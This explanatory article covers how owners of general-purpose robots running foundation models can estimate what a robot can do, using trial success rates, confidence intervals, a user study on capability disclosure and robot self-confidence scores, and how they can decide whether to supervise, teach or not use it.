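# How users of robot foundation models can learn what a robot can do and decide how closely to supervise it

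## Robot foundation models and the choice a user faces

A robot foundation model is a model trained on broad data that lets a robot attempt many physical tasks. Most industrial robots still repeat motions that an engineer programmed for one workstation, and they need a new program for each new job. A robot that runs on a foundation model tries to carry out requests made in ordinary words, such as "put the watering can on the shelf," even if nobody has tested it on them.

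This breadth makes it harder for users to know what the robot can do. A welding robot does one thing, so its owner knows what to expect, but the owner of a general-purpose robot can ask for almost anything, and the robot may start a task that it cannot finish. For each request, the owner has to decide whether to leave the robot alone, watch it, teach it first or not use it. Researchers in robotics and in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have proposed several ways to help owners decide, but they disagree about who should judge the robot's limits.

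### From camera images to movement

The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version as a model that converts vision and language input into motor control. The robot's cameras take pictures, and software converts the pictures and the instruction into long lists of numbers. A neural network uses these numbers to compute the next short stretch of movement, such as how far each joint of the arm should turn. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats. Roboticists use the word "policy" for the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. A policy can use more than pictures and words. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a single network that also takes in touch and the positions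 of the robot's joints, and that controls every motor in the body.

Engineers build such a policy largely from examples. A person controls the robot directly through a task, often from another place, which is called teleoperation, and the network learns to reproduce the movement the person chose at each moment. These recordings are slow to make, so companies first train the network on more plentiful data, a stage called pretraining. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, pretrains on video of people doing everyday activities. It gathers the video through a smartphone app and wearable cameras, according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Fine-tuning follows, using a smaller set of examples for a particular chore.

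Many systems split the work between a slow network and a fast one. In Figure's *Helix*, a large model interprets the scene and the instruction and sets a goal, which a smaller policy turns into motor commands 200 times a second. DeepMind also has a separate planning model, which Parada calls an "embodied reasoning" model. It talks with the user, works out the steps, passes them to the vision-language-action model and tracks progress until the task is done. Because the user talks with one model but depends on another to handle objects, a robot can discuss a chore fluently and still handle the objects badly.

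This loop contains no list of jobs the robot can do. The network computes a movement for any picture and instruction, and for the first few seconds, an attempt that is bound to fail can look much like one that will succeed.

### Why one success says little about the next

A robot that can unscrew a light bulb may be unable to screw one in, though it would be safe to assume that a person could do both. DeepMind tested its July 2026 model, Gemini Robotics 2, on the humanoid Apollo. With five-fingered hands, the robot scored 92% at unscrewing a bulb, 36% at screwing one in, 44% at tying a trash bag and 32% at a task with a dustpan, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With a different pair of hands, it picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% and from the floor 45.7%.

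The bulb result has a plausible mechanical explanation. Almost any twist in the right direction loosens a bulb, while putting one in requires lining up the threads before turning. The two jobs seem similar because people group tasks by purpose, but they require very different sequences of contacts and forces from the policy. The robot's body matters too. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the same model reached 89.6% at precision insertion on a pair of Franka arms with plain two-fingered grippers.

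Moving a robot to a new room raises a related problem called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested in and those it now faces. This happens constantly in homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists beds of different heights, towels of different sizes and materials, and half-hidden objects, among other examples. *π0.5* (2025), from the robot foundation model company Physical Intelligence, says that the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity, is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. *RDT2*, a research project on a model meant to control several kinds of robot, likewise says that most systems work well only in the settings and on the hardware they were trained on.

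Some changes from familiar conditions lower a robot's performance much more than others, and the harmful ones are hard for a layperson to spot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports scores for a 2025 model, since superseded, with partial credit for progress through a task. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 when the instructions were new, and 0.54 when the task called for new movements. An owner notices a new tablecloth at once but can't see whether a jar lid requires a wrist motion that the training data lacked.

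### Results from 30 homes and two factories

The best current results vary widely. On 17 September 2026 Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robot to work in them without any new training. Running the Helix 2.5 model, the robot completed 56% of its trials at tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds. A model without Helix 2.5's pretraining on human behaviour completed 9%, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Леви reports 237 successes in 420 attempts for Helix 2.5 and a success rate of 8.3% for the other model.

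Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure gave no partial credit, used one fixed version of the model per chore in all 30 homes, and counted a trial as failed if a person stepped in for safety. Tidying meant putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. For towel folding, the robot had three minutes to bring the four corners within about an inch of one another. Figure had trained the robot on all three chores, though in other places and with other toys, towels and bedding. The result therefore shows how the robot performs practised chores in homes that are new to it. It gives no success rate for chores the robot has never practised, which an owner can also request.

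The weaker model learned from the same examples of the three chores as the stronger one, with the same architecture and tests, and only the pretraining differed. On their own, examples of bed-making in other rooms produced about one success in eleven attempts when the room changed. The rest of the 56% success rate came from broad experience of how people move and handle things. That experience affects how far one success carries over to a new room, but an owner can't gauge it by watching a demonstration.

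The 56% figure is an average over chores with quite different success rates. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* reports that the robot made the bed in 67% of trials, folded the towels in 62% and cleared the toys in 40%. The number of toys explains part of that low score. If the robot had a 94% chance of clearing each toy, independent of the others, it would clear all of 14 toys in 0.94 to the power of 14, or about 42%, of its attempts. An owner who watched it pick up three toys in a row would probably expect it to clear them all.

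These trials also count very different outcomes as failures. A towel folded neatly in three and a half minutes is a failure, and so is a run that a person stopped because something was about to get hurt. The first hardly matters to the owner, but a success rate does not distinguish it from the second. Owners therefore also need failure cases, which are plain descriptions of how the robot failed, or is likely to fail, at a task.

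Two months later, on 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model. In a pilot with the robot maker Apptronik and with Mercedes-Benz, an Apollo 2 humanoid running the model worked on live production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each vehicle required. On this much narrower job, DeepMind reported a much higher success rate of 96%, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026).

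Much of the gap between 56% and 96% comes from differences between the jobs. The factory robots handle the same kinds of brackets, bins and trays every day, and Infobae reports the head of Apptronik as saying that the models improved a great deal in a few weeks of extra training before the move to the plant. Figure allowed no such preparation in its 30 homes. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, says developers must trade the highest accuracy in particular scenarios against the ability to do a wide range of tasks. A buyer who expects 96% from a robot in the kitchen is applying a figure from specialized factory work to a setting that requires a wide range of tasks.

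The factory figure also doesn't show how often somebody has to step in. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, points out that DeepMind did not disclose how long the task ran, how many trials it covered or how fast the line moved. In an older pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, according to Market Business News. If 96% is the success rate for single parts, a robot working at that pace would fail about three times an hour. BMW also put up extra safety barriers and partitions around its robot. Living rooms lack such barriers, which don't raise the success rate but do limit the damage from a failure.

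The research group Epoch AI assesses robots one task at a time for reasons like these. For each task, it records the success rate, the ways the robot fails, the speed, the cost, and how well the skill transfers to new environments and objects. It looks at whichever robot does the task best, which suits a survey of the field, but an owner needs the same information about their own robot in their own home.

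### The options open to the user

Under full autonomy, the robot carries out the task with nobody watching or ready to step in. In supervised execution, a person watches and can intervene, which means stopping the robot, correcting it or taking over. This person can be someone other than the owner and can watch from outside the house. For example, buyers of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, can schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores, according to Market Business News.

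Teaching means that a person gives demonstrations or corrections that change how the robot does the task later. Figure wrote that a single new behaviour used to take either hours of programming by an expert or thousands of demonstrations. According to Parada, DeepMind now adapts its smaller model to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data and typically fewer than 200 examples. A new chore in an owner's home may need more or less data than a new robot body, but this reduction helps explain why teaching has become a realistic option outside the laboratory.

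The owner can also do the job by hand, give it to somebody else or leave it undone. Comparisons of robots tend to omit these options because a task the robot isn't given produces no data. Not using the robot is plainly the right choice for many tasks, such as lifting a sleeping infant.

Choosing well among these options means relying on the robot where it is competent and not elsewhere. John Lee and Katrina See (2004) call this appropriate reliance in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems. They distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. They define trust as the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much use it where it fails, and people who trust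 it too little leave a capable machine idle.

Lee and See wanted trust to have resolution and specificity as well as a correct overall level. Resolution means that differences in the machine's ability produce matching differences in trust. Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function or occasion rather than to the whole machine. The light-bulb example shows why this matters for general-purpose robots. An owner whose trust matches the average of 92% and 36% would trust the robot too little with one job and too much with the other.

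"Calibrated" has a different meaning when it describes a machine's estimates. They are calibrated if the stated probabilities match reality, so that tasks rated 80% likely to succeed do succeed about 80% of the time. A user's trust can be calibrated without the robot giving calibrated estimates, and vice versa. A cook who has worked beside a kitchen robot for a year may know exactly when to stay close, even if the robot has never displayed a probability. Conversely, if a robot had displayed "56%" before every one of Figure's trials, its estimates would have been calibrated over the whole set, but an owner who relied on them would have trusted it too little with beds and too much with toys.

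### Comparing the costs

A small calculation shows what the user has to know. All the numbers in it are invented, and the unit can be minutes, dollars or any other measure of trouble. Let p be the chance that the robot succeeds at a task without help and F the cost of a failure. Watching costs s each time, and a watcher prevents the harm in a fraction c of the failures. Teaching costs T once, serves n later uses and raises the success rate to q. The expected cost of one use is then:

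- full autonomy: (1 − p)F
- supervised execution: s + (1 − p)(1 − c)F
- teaching: T/n + (1 − q)F

Suppose the robot succeeds 80% of the time (p = 0.8) and a failure costs 50. Watching costs 5 per use and prevents the harm in 70% of failures. Teaching costs 40, spread over 20 later uses, and raises the success rate to 95%. The expected cost per use is then 0.2 × 50 = 10 for leaving the robot alone, 5 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 50 = 8 for watching it, and 40/20 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.5 for teaching it, so teaching is the best choice. The table shows what happens when the robot starts out better or the owner needs the task only twice.

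| Success rate p | Later uses n | Full autonomy | Supervised | Taught | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 4.5 | teach |
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | teach, narrowly |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 22.5 | watch |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 22.5 | leave alone |

With only two uses ahead, teaching isn't worthwhile, because half of the effort it takes counts against each use. Watching is then better than leaving when s is less than (1 − p)cF, which with these numbers means when p is below about 0.86. For example, the owner does better to watch at p = 0.8 and to leave at 0.9. Over 20 uses, teaching remains the best option until p passes 0.91.

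The result of the supervision formula depends heavily on c, the share of failures in which a watcher prevents the harm. If that share were only 30%, watching would cost 12 per use at p = 0.8, more than leaving the robot alone. How often a watcher can prevent the harm has to be measured, and it varies with how fast the failure happens.

Declining to use the robot also has a cost, that of doing the job another way or leaving it undone. If folding the towels by hand costs 4, the owner should fold them, because every option in the first row of the table costs more. A large F also favors declining. With F at 1,000 and everything else as in the first row, including the 80% success rate, full autonomy costs 200 per use, supervision 65 and teaching 52. A person who could do the job for less than 52 should not use the robot.

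By the same arithmetic, capability disclosure, meaning any information given to a user about what the robot can do, how often it fails and how it fails, is useful when it changes the user's choice. For an owner with no time to teach, learning that p is 0.7 rather than 0.6 doesn't change the choice, because watching is better at both values. Learning that p is 0.8 rather than 0.9 does change it, and saves 2 per use.

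We can use DeepMind's bulb results for p, keeping the same invented costs and leaving out teaching. An owner who knows only the average success rate of 64% will watch both jobs, at a mean cost of 10.4. An owner who knows the rate for each job will leave the robot alone to unscrew bulbs, at a cost of 4, and watch it screw them in, at a cost of 14.6, which lowers the mean to 9.3. The gain comes entirely from knowing the two rates separately. This assumes that people interpret such numbers correctly, which researchers have begun to test with non-experts.

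An owner can usually put a rough value on s and n, but p and F are harder to estimate because they depend on how competent the robot is at this task in this room and how it is likely to fail. There are five competing views on where that knowledge should come from. The first is that users should see the robot's record, including how often it has succeeded at comparable tasks and what its failures looked like. The second is that the robot should state its own confidence before it starts or while it works. The third is that the robot should compare the costs itself and decide when to act, when to ask for help and when to ask for teaching. The fourth is that people learn a robot's limits best by seeing it work and teaching it themselves. The fifth is that the makers should restrict what the robot may attempt and provide the supervision.

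## The view that users should see the robot's record

On this view, a robot's maker should publish its successes and failures at each task and leave the decision to the owner.

On this view, owners should see the robot's record because they know things about the job that the maker doesn't. A robot that drops one cup in five is good enough for plastic beakers but not for inherited glasses. The maker can measure the drop rate, but only the owner knows which cups the robot will handle, how much time there is to watch it, and how often the job will come up again. The task success rate gives the owner p, the chance of success in the earlier cost comparison, and the failure cases help the owner estimate F, the cost of a failure.

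A record is also easy to check. Outsiders can watch the recordings, count the successes and repeat the tests. When a robot reports 90% confidence, nobody can tell whether that figure is accurate without a record of how often the robot succeeded when it reported 90% before. Publishing the record takes little extra work, because developers already run these tests to compare versions of a model.

All this assumes that people without training in robotics can read such a record and use it sensibly.

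### What non-experts did with the numbers

In February 2026, researchers published a direct test of that assumption. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Of the 101 who remained, 74 had little or no experience with robots.

Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as lifting an orange out of a bowl or pushing down a toaster lever. The researchers took the tasks, videos and results from published work on robot models, and the mean success rate was about 66%. For each task, participants saw a picture, a description and an information box with up to four items:

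- the robot's estimate of its success rate at the task
- the robot's estimate of how it might fail
- its real success rate at a similar task
- a real failure case from the similar task

The researchers used every combination of the four, from an empty box to a full one. Participants rated their confidence and comfort, watched a video of the robot's attempt, then answered more questions.

Most people found each of the four items useful. The real success rate at a similar task ranked highest, with 84% agreeing that it was useful, followed by the estimated success rate (79%), the real failure cases (71%) and the estimated failure cases (63%).

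Participants were also more comfortable with having the robot do the task at home, and more willing to trust it to work alone, when the success rates were higher. Success rates accounted for about 26% of the variation in each of these answers, while the number of items in the box accounted for only about 1%. People were evidently reading the numbers rather than being reassured by the amount of text.

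Learning about failure cases did not make anyone more comfortable, and there is no reason it should. Knowing that a robot may drop a can on the counter is not reassuring, but it is useful if the owner then clears the counter. The experiment did not measure that kind of response.

In their written answers, 31 participants preferred to rely on real data and 30 on the robot's estimates. Those who preferred the estimates liked that the estimates were about the specific task at hand. Eighteen participants said they trusted the estimates, while 11 were skeptical and mostly wanted proof of what the robot had already done. Twenty combined the evidence in some order, for example by starting with the estimate and using the real data as support. Five of those 20 had a cut-off in mind, and one was uneasy about any rate below 70%.

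The researchers also asked participants what else would help. The most common request, from 38 people, was for more of the same four kinds of information. Others wanted to know about the robot's strength, dexterity and sensors, and eight asked how fast it worked. Thirteen wanted the real success rate at the requested task, and eight wanted to watch the robot try the task several times. Although participants had rated failure cases below success rates, 23 asked for more information about failures, including what the robot might damage. A few asked how bad a failure could get or whether the robot could recover from one.

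A smaller follow-up put 14 people beside a real robot arm in the lobby of a university building as it repeatedly tried to place soup cans on a shelf. The arm ran a policy trained only for that job, not a foundation model. Most of the 14 again found all four kinds of information useful, with no significant difference among the four. Their worries were more concrete than those of the online participants. One asked whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another worried about a can falling on the ceramic tiles at home. People who hold this view want users to apply such knowledge of their own homes, because makers can't test a robot in every home.

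### What the experiment leaves open

In the online experiment, the researchers presented the robot's true results for each task as its own estimates, so a participant who saw an estimate of four successes in five tries was seeing the robot's actual success rate. The experiment shows how people use an accurate estimate, but it gives no evidence that a robot can produce one.

Even with these accurate figures, participants did not predict outcomes especially well. Those who saw the estimated success rate were right 61.9% of the time, and the other three kinds of information did not significantly improve accuracy. If the attempts in the videos succeeded as often as the published rates imply, always predicting success would have been right about 66% of the time, and predicting success when the rate was above 50% and failure otherwise would have been right about 76% of the time.

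That comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because nobody asked them to predict success or failure. The researchers inferred predictions from responses to the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task," counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success and every other answer, including "neutral," as a prediction of failure. A person who thought the robot had a 60% chance of success and chose "neutral" would count as having predicted failure. The 61.9% partly reflects how readily people call themselves confident, so it is weak evidence either way about their ability to forecast.

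Another result gives more direct evidence of whether participants' confidence was calibrated. When they gave the highest confidence rating, the estimated success rate they saw averaged only about 76%. A robot with that rate fails about one time in four, which many owners would consider too often for an unsupervised job.

Participants also never chose between full autonomy, supervision and teaching. They rated whether they would spend time improving the robot before letting it try, but they didn't have to spend that time or risk their belongings. The study supports the claim that non-experts understand success rates and want to see them, along with failure cases. It does not show that this information improves their decisions, which later experiments on trust address more directly.

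### How little a few attempts show

Participants saw the results as counts and percentages, such as "4/5 times, or 80%." Eleven of the 16 tasks had just five recorded attempts, and none had more than 12. Such small samples are normal in robotics, and they leave the true success rate very uncertain.

Four successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99.5%. This range is the standard 95% confidence interval, calculated by the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method. A robot with a true rate of 28% would succeed at least four times in about one of every 40 such tests, and a robot with a true rate of 99.5% would fail at least once about as rarely. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows as the number of attempts grows.

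| Record | Rate shown | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

A perfect record is the most misleading kind. In the experiment, the robot succeeded in all five attempts at wiping a cutting board, so the box for that task showed 100%. The usual textbook formula gives that result a margin of error of zero. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends the exact interval or the related Wilson interval when rates are close to 0 or 100%.

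In the earlier cost comparison, the expected cost rises in a straight line with the chance of failure, so the owner needs only a sensible average of the possible success rates. One simple way to get it is to treat every true rate as equally likely before the first test. The average is then the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. Four successes in five attempts give 5/7, or 71%, and five in five give 6/7, or 86%. With the invented costs used earlier, watching the robot and leaving it alone cost the same at 86%, so an owner whose only evidence is five successes in a row would still have no reason to prefer leaving it alone.

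Measuring a success rate precisely takes far more attempts. Arkhangelskiy (2026) calculates in *PhAIL*, a benchmark for vision-language-action models on a real robot, that an interval of plus or minus five percentage points takes about 380 attempts. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 attempts with each. The survey also describes a method that saves up to 32% of the attempts by stopping the test as soon as the answer is clear.

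These calculations assume that attempts are independent, and in robot tests they often aren't. Figure's 237 successes in 420 attempts give an interval of about 52% to 61% if we treat every attempt as independent. But Figure ran them in only 30 homes, and attempts in the same home share its lighting, furniture and floor, so the real uncertainty about the next home is larger.

A record of only a few attempts can also miss failures. A failure that happens once in 100 attempts has a 90% chance of not turning up in ten tests, and a 61% chance of not turning up in 50. Almost any record will include common failures, such as missing the handle, but it probably won't include rare ones, which may be more serious. The experiment had no failure case to show for the cutting board because the robot had not failed in its five attempts.

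A maker could partly address this problem by showing the interval next to the rate, as in "Succeeded 4 times in 5; the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%." This is awkward to read, but an owner who sees it is less likely to assume that the robot succeeds 80% of the time. The experiment did not include intervals, so how non-experts would interpret them in this setting is unknown.

### Records from similar tasks

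An owner who asks a robot to do a new task has to rely on its record on some other task, and it isn't obvious which one. Nineteen participants in the online experiment said the value of the real data depended on how similar the two tasks were. One of them said they would ignore the data and go with a gut feeling if the tasks weren't similar enough.

The researchers used human coding to decide which tasks were similar. The pairs look reasonable, but the robot's success rate could differ greatly within a pair. It succeeded four times in five at putting a can of soup in the refrigerator, but only once in five at putting a bottle of tea in the refrigerator door. Another pair, closing an oven door and pushing down a toaster lever, had the same two success rates.

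Across all 16 tasks, an owner who used the similar task's success rate to predict that of the requested task would have been off by 30 percentage points on average. Assuming the overall average of 66% for every task would have been off by only about 19 points. The comparison slightly favors the overall average, which was calculated from the same results. Nine of the 16 pairs also paired results from two different models, although participants read about them as one robot.

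Small samples make it hard to say why the pairs differed. If the soup and the tea were equally difficult for the robot, a split at least as uneven as four successes against one would still happen by chance about one time in five, so the record can't show whether bottles are harder than cans.

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports a sharper case, based on five attempts per task on a real robot. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 put a doll in a basket all five times when the instruction named the doll, but failed all five times when the instruction described it only as something a child sleeps with. It also moved a computer mouse to a plate every time when the instruction named the mouse, but never when the instruction asked for the object that controls a cursor. If the two instructions for a task were equally hard, a split of five successes to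 none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A person would consider them nearly the same request, and an owner might well switch from one wording to the other without noticing.

A robot can have quite different records even on the same task with the same wording. Arkhangelskiy found that moving a camera and a bin from the same side to opposite sides changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between the two best models in the benchmark.

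Testers can vary the conditions and report which changes cause trouble, instead of looking for the most similar task. In simulation, *RoboLab* (2026) does this for language by keeping the scene and the goal fixed and changing the wording from precise to vague. On real hardware, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes software that picks the next test condition according to how much the result would add to what the testers know. The paper checks the method with more than 700 real attempts on each of three tasks. With a budget of 100 attempts, the method typically saved 20 to 40 attempts compared with choosing conditions at random, and it helped identify where the robot was likely to fail. An owner could learn from a record of these conditions that the robot has trouble with, say, transparent objects, whatever the chore.

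The ways a robot fails may carry over between situations better than its success rate does. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several general-purpose policies on tasks that need everyday reasoning, such as picking up a partly hidden object. No policy succeeded more than 30% of the time at any task, and policies with different designs tended to fail in the same main ways. If this is true of household robots more widely, a description of how one model fails could remain useful after a software update makes its old success rate out of date.

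The view is therefore well supported for chores that a robot does repeatedly, such as making beds, because a maker can collect hundreds of attempts. It is weakest for novel requests, even though the ability to handle them is what makes a general-purpose robot attractive. The robot has no record on such requests, and nobody yet has a good way to choose a substitute.

### What developers publish now

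Most developers publish much less than this view would require. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on robot models, including well-known ones from Google, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia. The papers typically used 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 60 attempts for tests of robots that handle objects.

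Some groups, such as the Toyota Research Institute, test more carefully. The institute runs 50 real attempts per task for each policy and condition, according to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), and the people running the tests don't know which policy they are watching. It has warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise." Even 50 attempts leave an interval 24 points wide around a success rate of 80%, as the table above shows, so this practice is close to a minimum.

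Larger comparisons often leave out what an owner needs to know. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven universities and institutes compared seven general-purpose policies in more than 600 head-to-head tests on real robots. The evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings, so the tests covered more variety than a single laboratory could. The resulting ranking helps a developer choose between models, but an owner can't tell from it how often a robot running even the top-ranked policy will drop a plate.

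Makers' own figures can be hard to interpret. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.5 succeeded 83% of the time with familiar objects and 94% with unfamiliar ones. The model may be better at handling unfamiliar objects, the ones tested may have been easier to handle, or the difference may be noise. A confidence interval would help rule out noise. Google DeepMind reports a progress score of 0.70 for Gemini Robotics 1.5 on new tasks. This differs from a success rate because a robot would score 0.70 if it finished 70% of its attempts and made no progress in the rest, or if it always stopped 70% of the way through.

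Model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model and its limits, would be an obvious place for a record. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is a card for a model that runs on the robot itself. It reports that success rates on two robots rose with the amount of training data, to 53.3% on one and 75.6% on the other, but gives no trial counts or failure cases. The percentages for the robot with the lower rate are all multiples of one fifteenth, which would fit 15 attempts for each percentage. In that case, 53.3% means 8 successes in 15, and the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 79%. The card's only sentence on known limitations notes the model's limited ability with unfamiliar tasks and with robots that have many joints. For Gemini Robotics ER 2, an embodied reasoning model used partly to detect whether a task has succeeded, Google DeepMind (2026)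 refers readers to the limitations of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model.

Hardly any developers describe a way for the robot to explain its limits to the user. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) checks the papers on 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use. One criterion requires a clear explanation, before and during a job, of what the robot can and can't do, including whether the requested task is feasible. It is one of 14 criteria on explainability and trust, and only 21.9% of the models met any of the 14. The paper's totals imply about 77 cases of a model meeting one of the 14, of which 63 were for a different criterion, on explaining benchmark results. At most about 16 of the 324 models can therefore have met the criterion on explaining what the robot can and can't do.

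A language model made these ratings and was told to reject anything that a paper did not clearly support. On three papers that a human expert also rated, it missed about 23% of the criteria that the expert accepted. So the true number may be somewhat higher than 16, but it would still be a small share of the field.

*PhAIL* comes closest to what the view recommends. Arkhangelskiy had four models move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and published video and sensor data for every attempt, so anyone can look at the failures instead of relying on a summary. One model tended to drop things, while another needed a safety stop in 18.6% of its runs, compared with about 2% to 4% for the others. An owner might accept a robot that drops things but not one that needs so many safety stops.

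The benchmark also measures how long each success takes, which some participants in the online experiment had asked about. The best models took about seven times as long as a person controlling the same robot. Four reasonable ways of summarizing the same attempts put three different models first. This is a reason to give owners more than one summary number, though few will want to sort through hundreds of videos.

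### Demonstration videos

Most people see a robot in its maker's videos long before they see a success rate. A video records one attempt, and viewers often can't tell how many other attempts the maker filmed or whether a person was controlling the robot.

Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten popular videos from six makers, along with the makers' pages, on 28 October 2026. Three videos, all from Figure, had labels describing the robot as autonomous. One from AGIBOT had partial labels, and five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH had none. Token Runner could not check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. None of the videos indicated when a person was steering. A missing label doesn't mean that a person was steering. Unitree, for instance, had labelled an earlier post "Fully Autonomous" but put no such label on the launch post for its newest robot,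 which had more than 14 million impressions on X.

The difference matters because some home robots rely on remote operators. Token Runner recounts that a person in another room was controlling 1X's NEO when the Wall Street Journal tested it in October 2025. Bernt Børnich of 1X said at the time that every action labeled as AI in the company's launch video was fully autonomous. Labeling individual scenes this way lets viewers distinguish what the robot can do from what its operator can do.

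Figure states on its page for the dishwasher demonstration that the robot worked for four minutes with no resets and no human intervention. The robot carried out 61 actions in a row, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no data on error rates. Small risks add up, as with the toys in the 30-home trials. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would complete all 61 only about 54% of the time. Viewers can't tell from the video whether it shows the first attempt or the twentieth.

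Editing and preparation can make a robot look more capable than it is. Rivière and Denain (2026) note in *Where Autonomy Works* that most robot demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips. In one, a Physical Intelligence robot unlocks a door with a key. A viewer would naturally conclude that the robot can open doors in general, but it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that it had trained on that particular lock. They treat Figure's uncut hour of package sorting, with a claimed accuracy of 95%, as better evidence because it shows the occasional mistakes. Even a short clip would be more useful if its maker captioned it with the number of attempts and successes and whether the robot had practised with the same objects.

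## The view that the robot should state its own confidence

Supporters of self-assessment argue that the robot should estimate its own chance of success, tell the owner before it starts, and revise the estimate as it works. No published record covers a request to lift a particular casserole out of a particular oven. The maker has never seen the kitchen, and a record from a similar task can mislead, as happened with the soup can and the tea bottle. But the robot has its cameras pointed at the oven and runs the network that will move its arm.

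Such an estimate can also change with the situation. If somebody leaves a toy on the floor in front of the oven, a robot that sees the toy can lower its estimate, whereas a record of 80% stays the same. The online experiment did not establish whether a robot can produce accurate estimates.

Researchers have tried two main ways to produce a robot's confidence estimates. The robot can simulate the task and count how often the simulated attempts succeed, or software can check the robot's policy for signs of uncertainty.

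### Simulating the task beforehand

The best-developed method based on simulation is Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, from the University of Colorado Boulder. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, divide a robot's confidence into five parts:

- whether it has understood what the user wants
- whether its model of the world is accurate
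- whether its planning method is good enough for the task
- whether the likely outcomes are acceptable
- how it has done on similar tasks before

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) report in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* that, until recently, researchers had fully implemented and tested only the parts on planning and outcomes. The outcome score comes closest to what an owner wants to know.

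To compute it, the robot simulates the task many times and compares each result with a threshold that the user has set. Let U be the average amount by which the results beat the threshold, counting any result below it as zero. Let L be the average shortfall, counting any result above the threshold as zero. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, define the score as:

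score = 2 / (1 + e^(−k log(U/L))) − 1

The constant k sets how sharply the score changes with U and L. When k is 1, the formula simplifies to (U − L) / (U + L), which ranges from −1 when every simulated run falls short to 1 when none does.

Suppose an owner wants the table cleared within ten minutes, and the robot simulates the job 100 times. It finishes two minutes early in 80 runs and four minutes late in the other 20. Averaged over all the runs, the time early is U = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 minutes and the time late is L = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 minutes. The score is (U − L)/(U + L) = 0.8/2.4, or about 0.33. If the 20 late runs were each 12 minutes late, L would be 2.4 and the score would drop to −0.2, although 80% of the runs would still meet the deadline. The score is therefore not a probability of success, and 0.33 does not mean a one-in-three chance of finishing on time.

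Without the logarithm, the formula could never produce a score in the lower half of the scale, because U and L can't be negative and so neither can their ratio. The logarithm of the ratio is negative whenever L is larger than U. Conlon and colleagues' 2024 paper and *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) both omit the logarithm from their formulas. But the 2024 paper reports confidence close to the bottom of the scale for a robot whose path is blocked, so the software presumably used the original definition.

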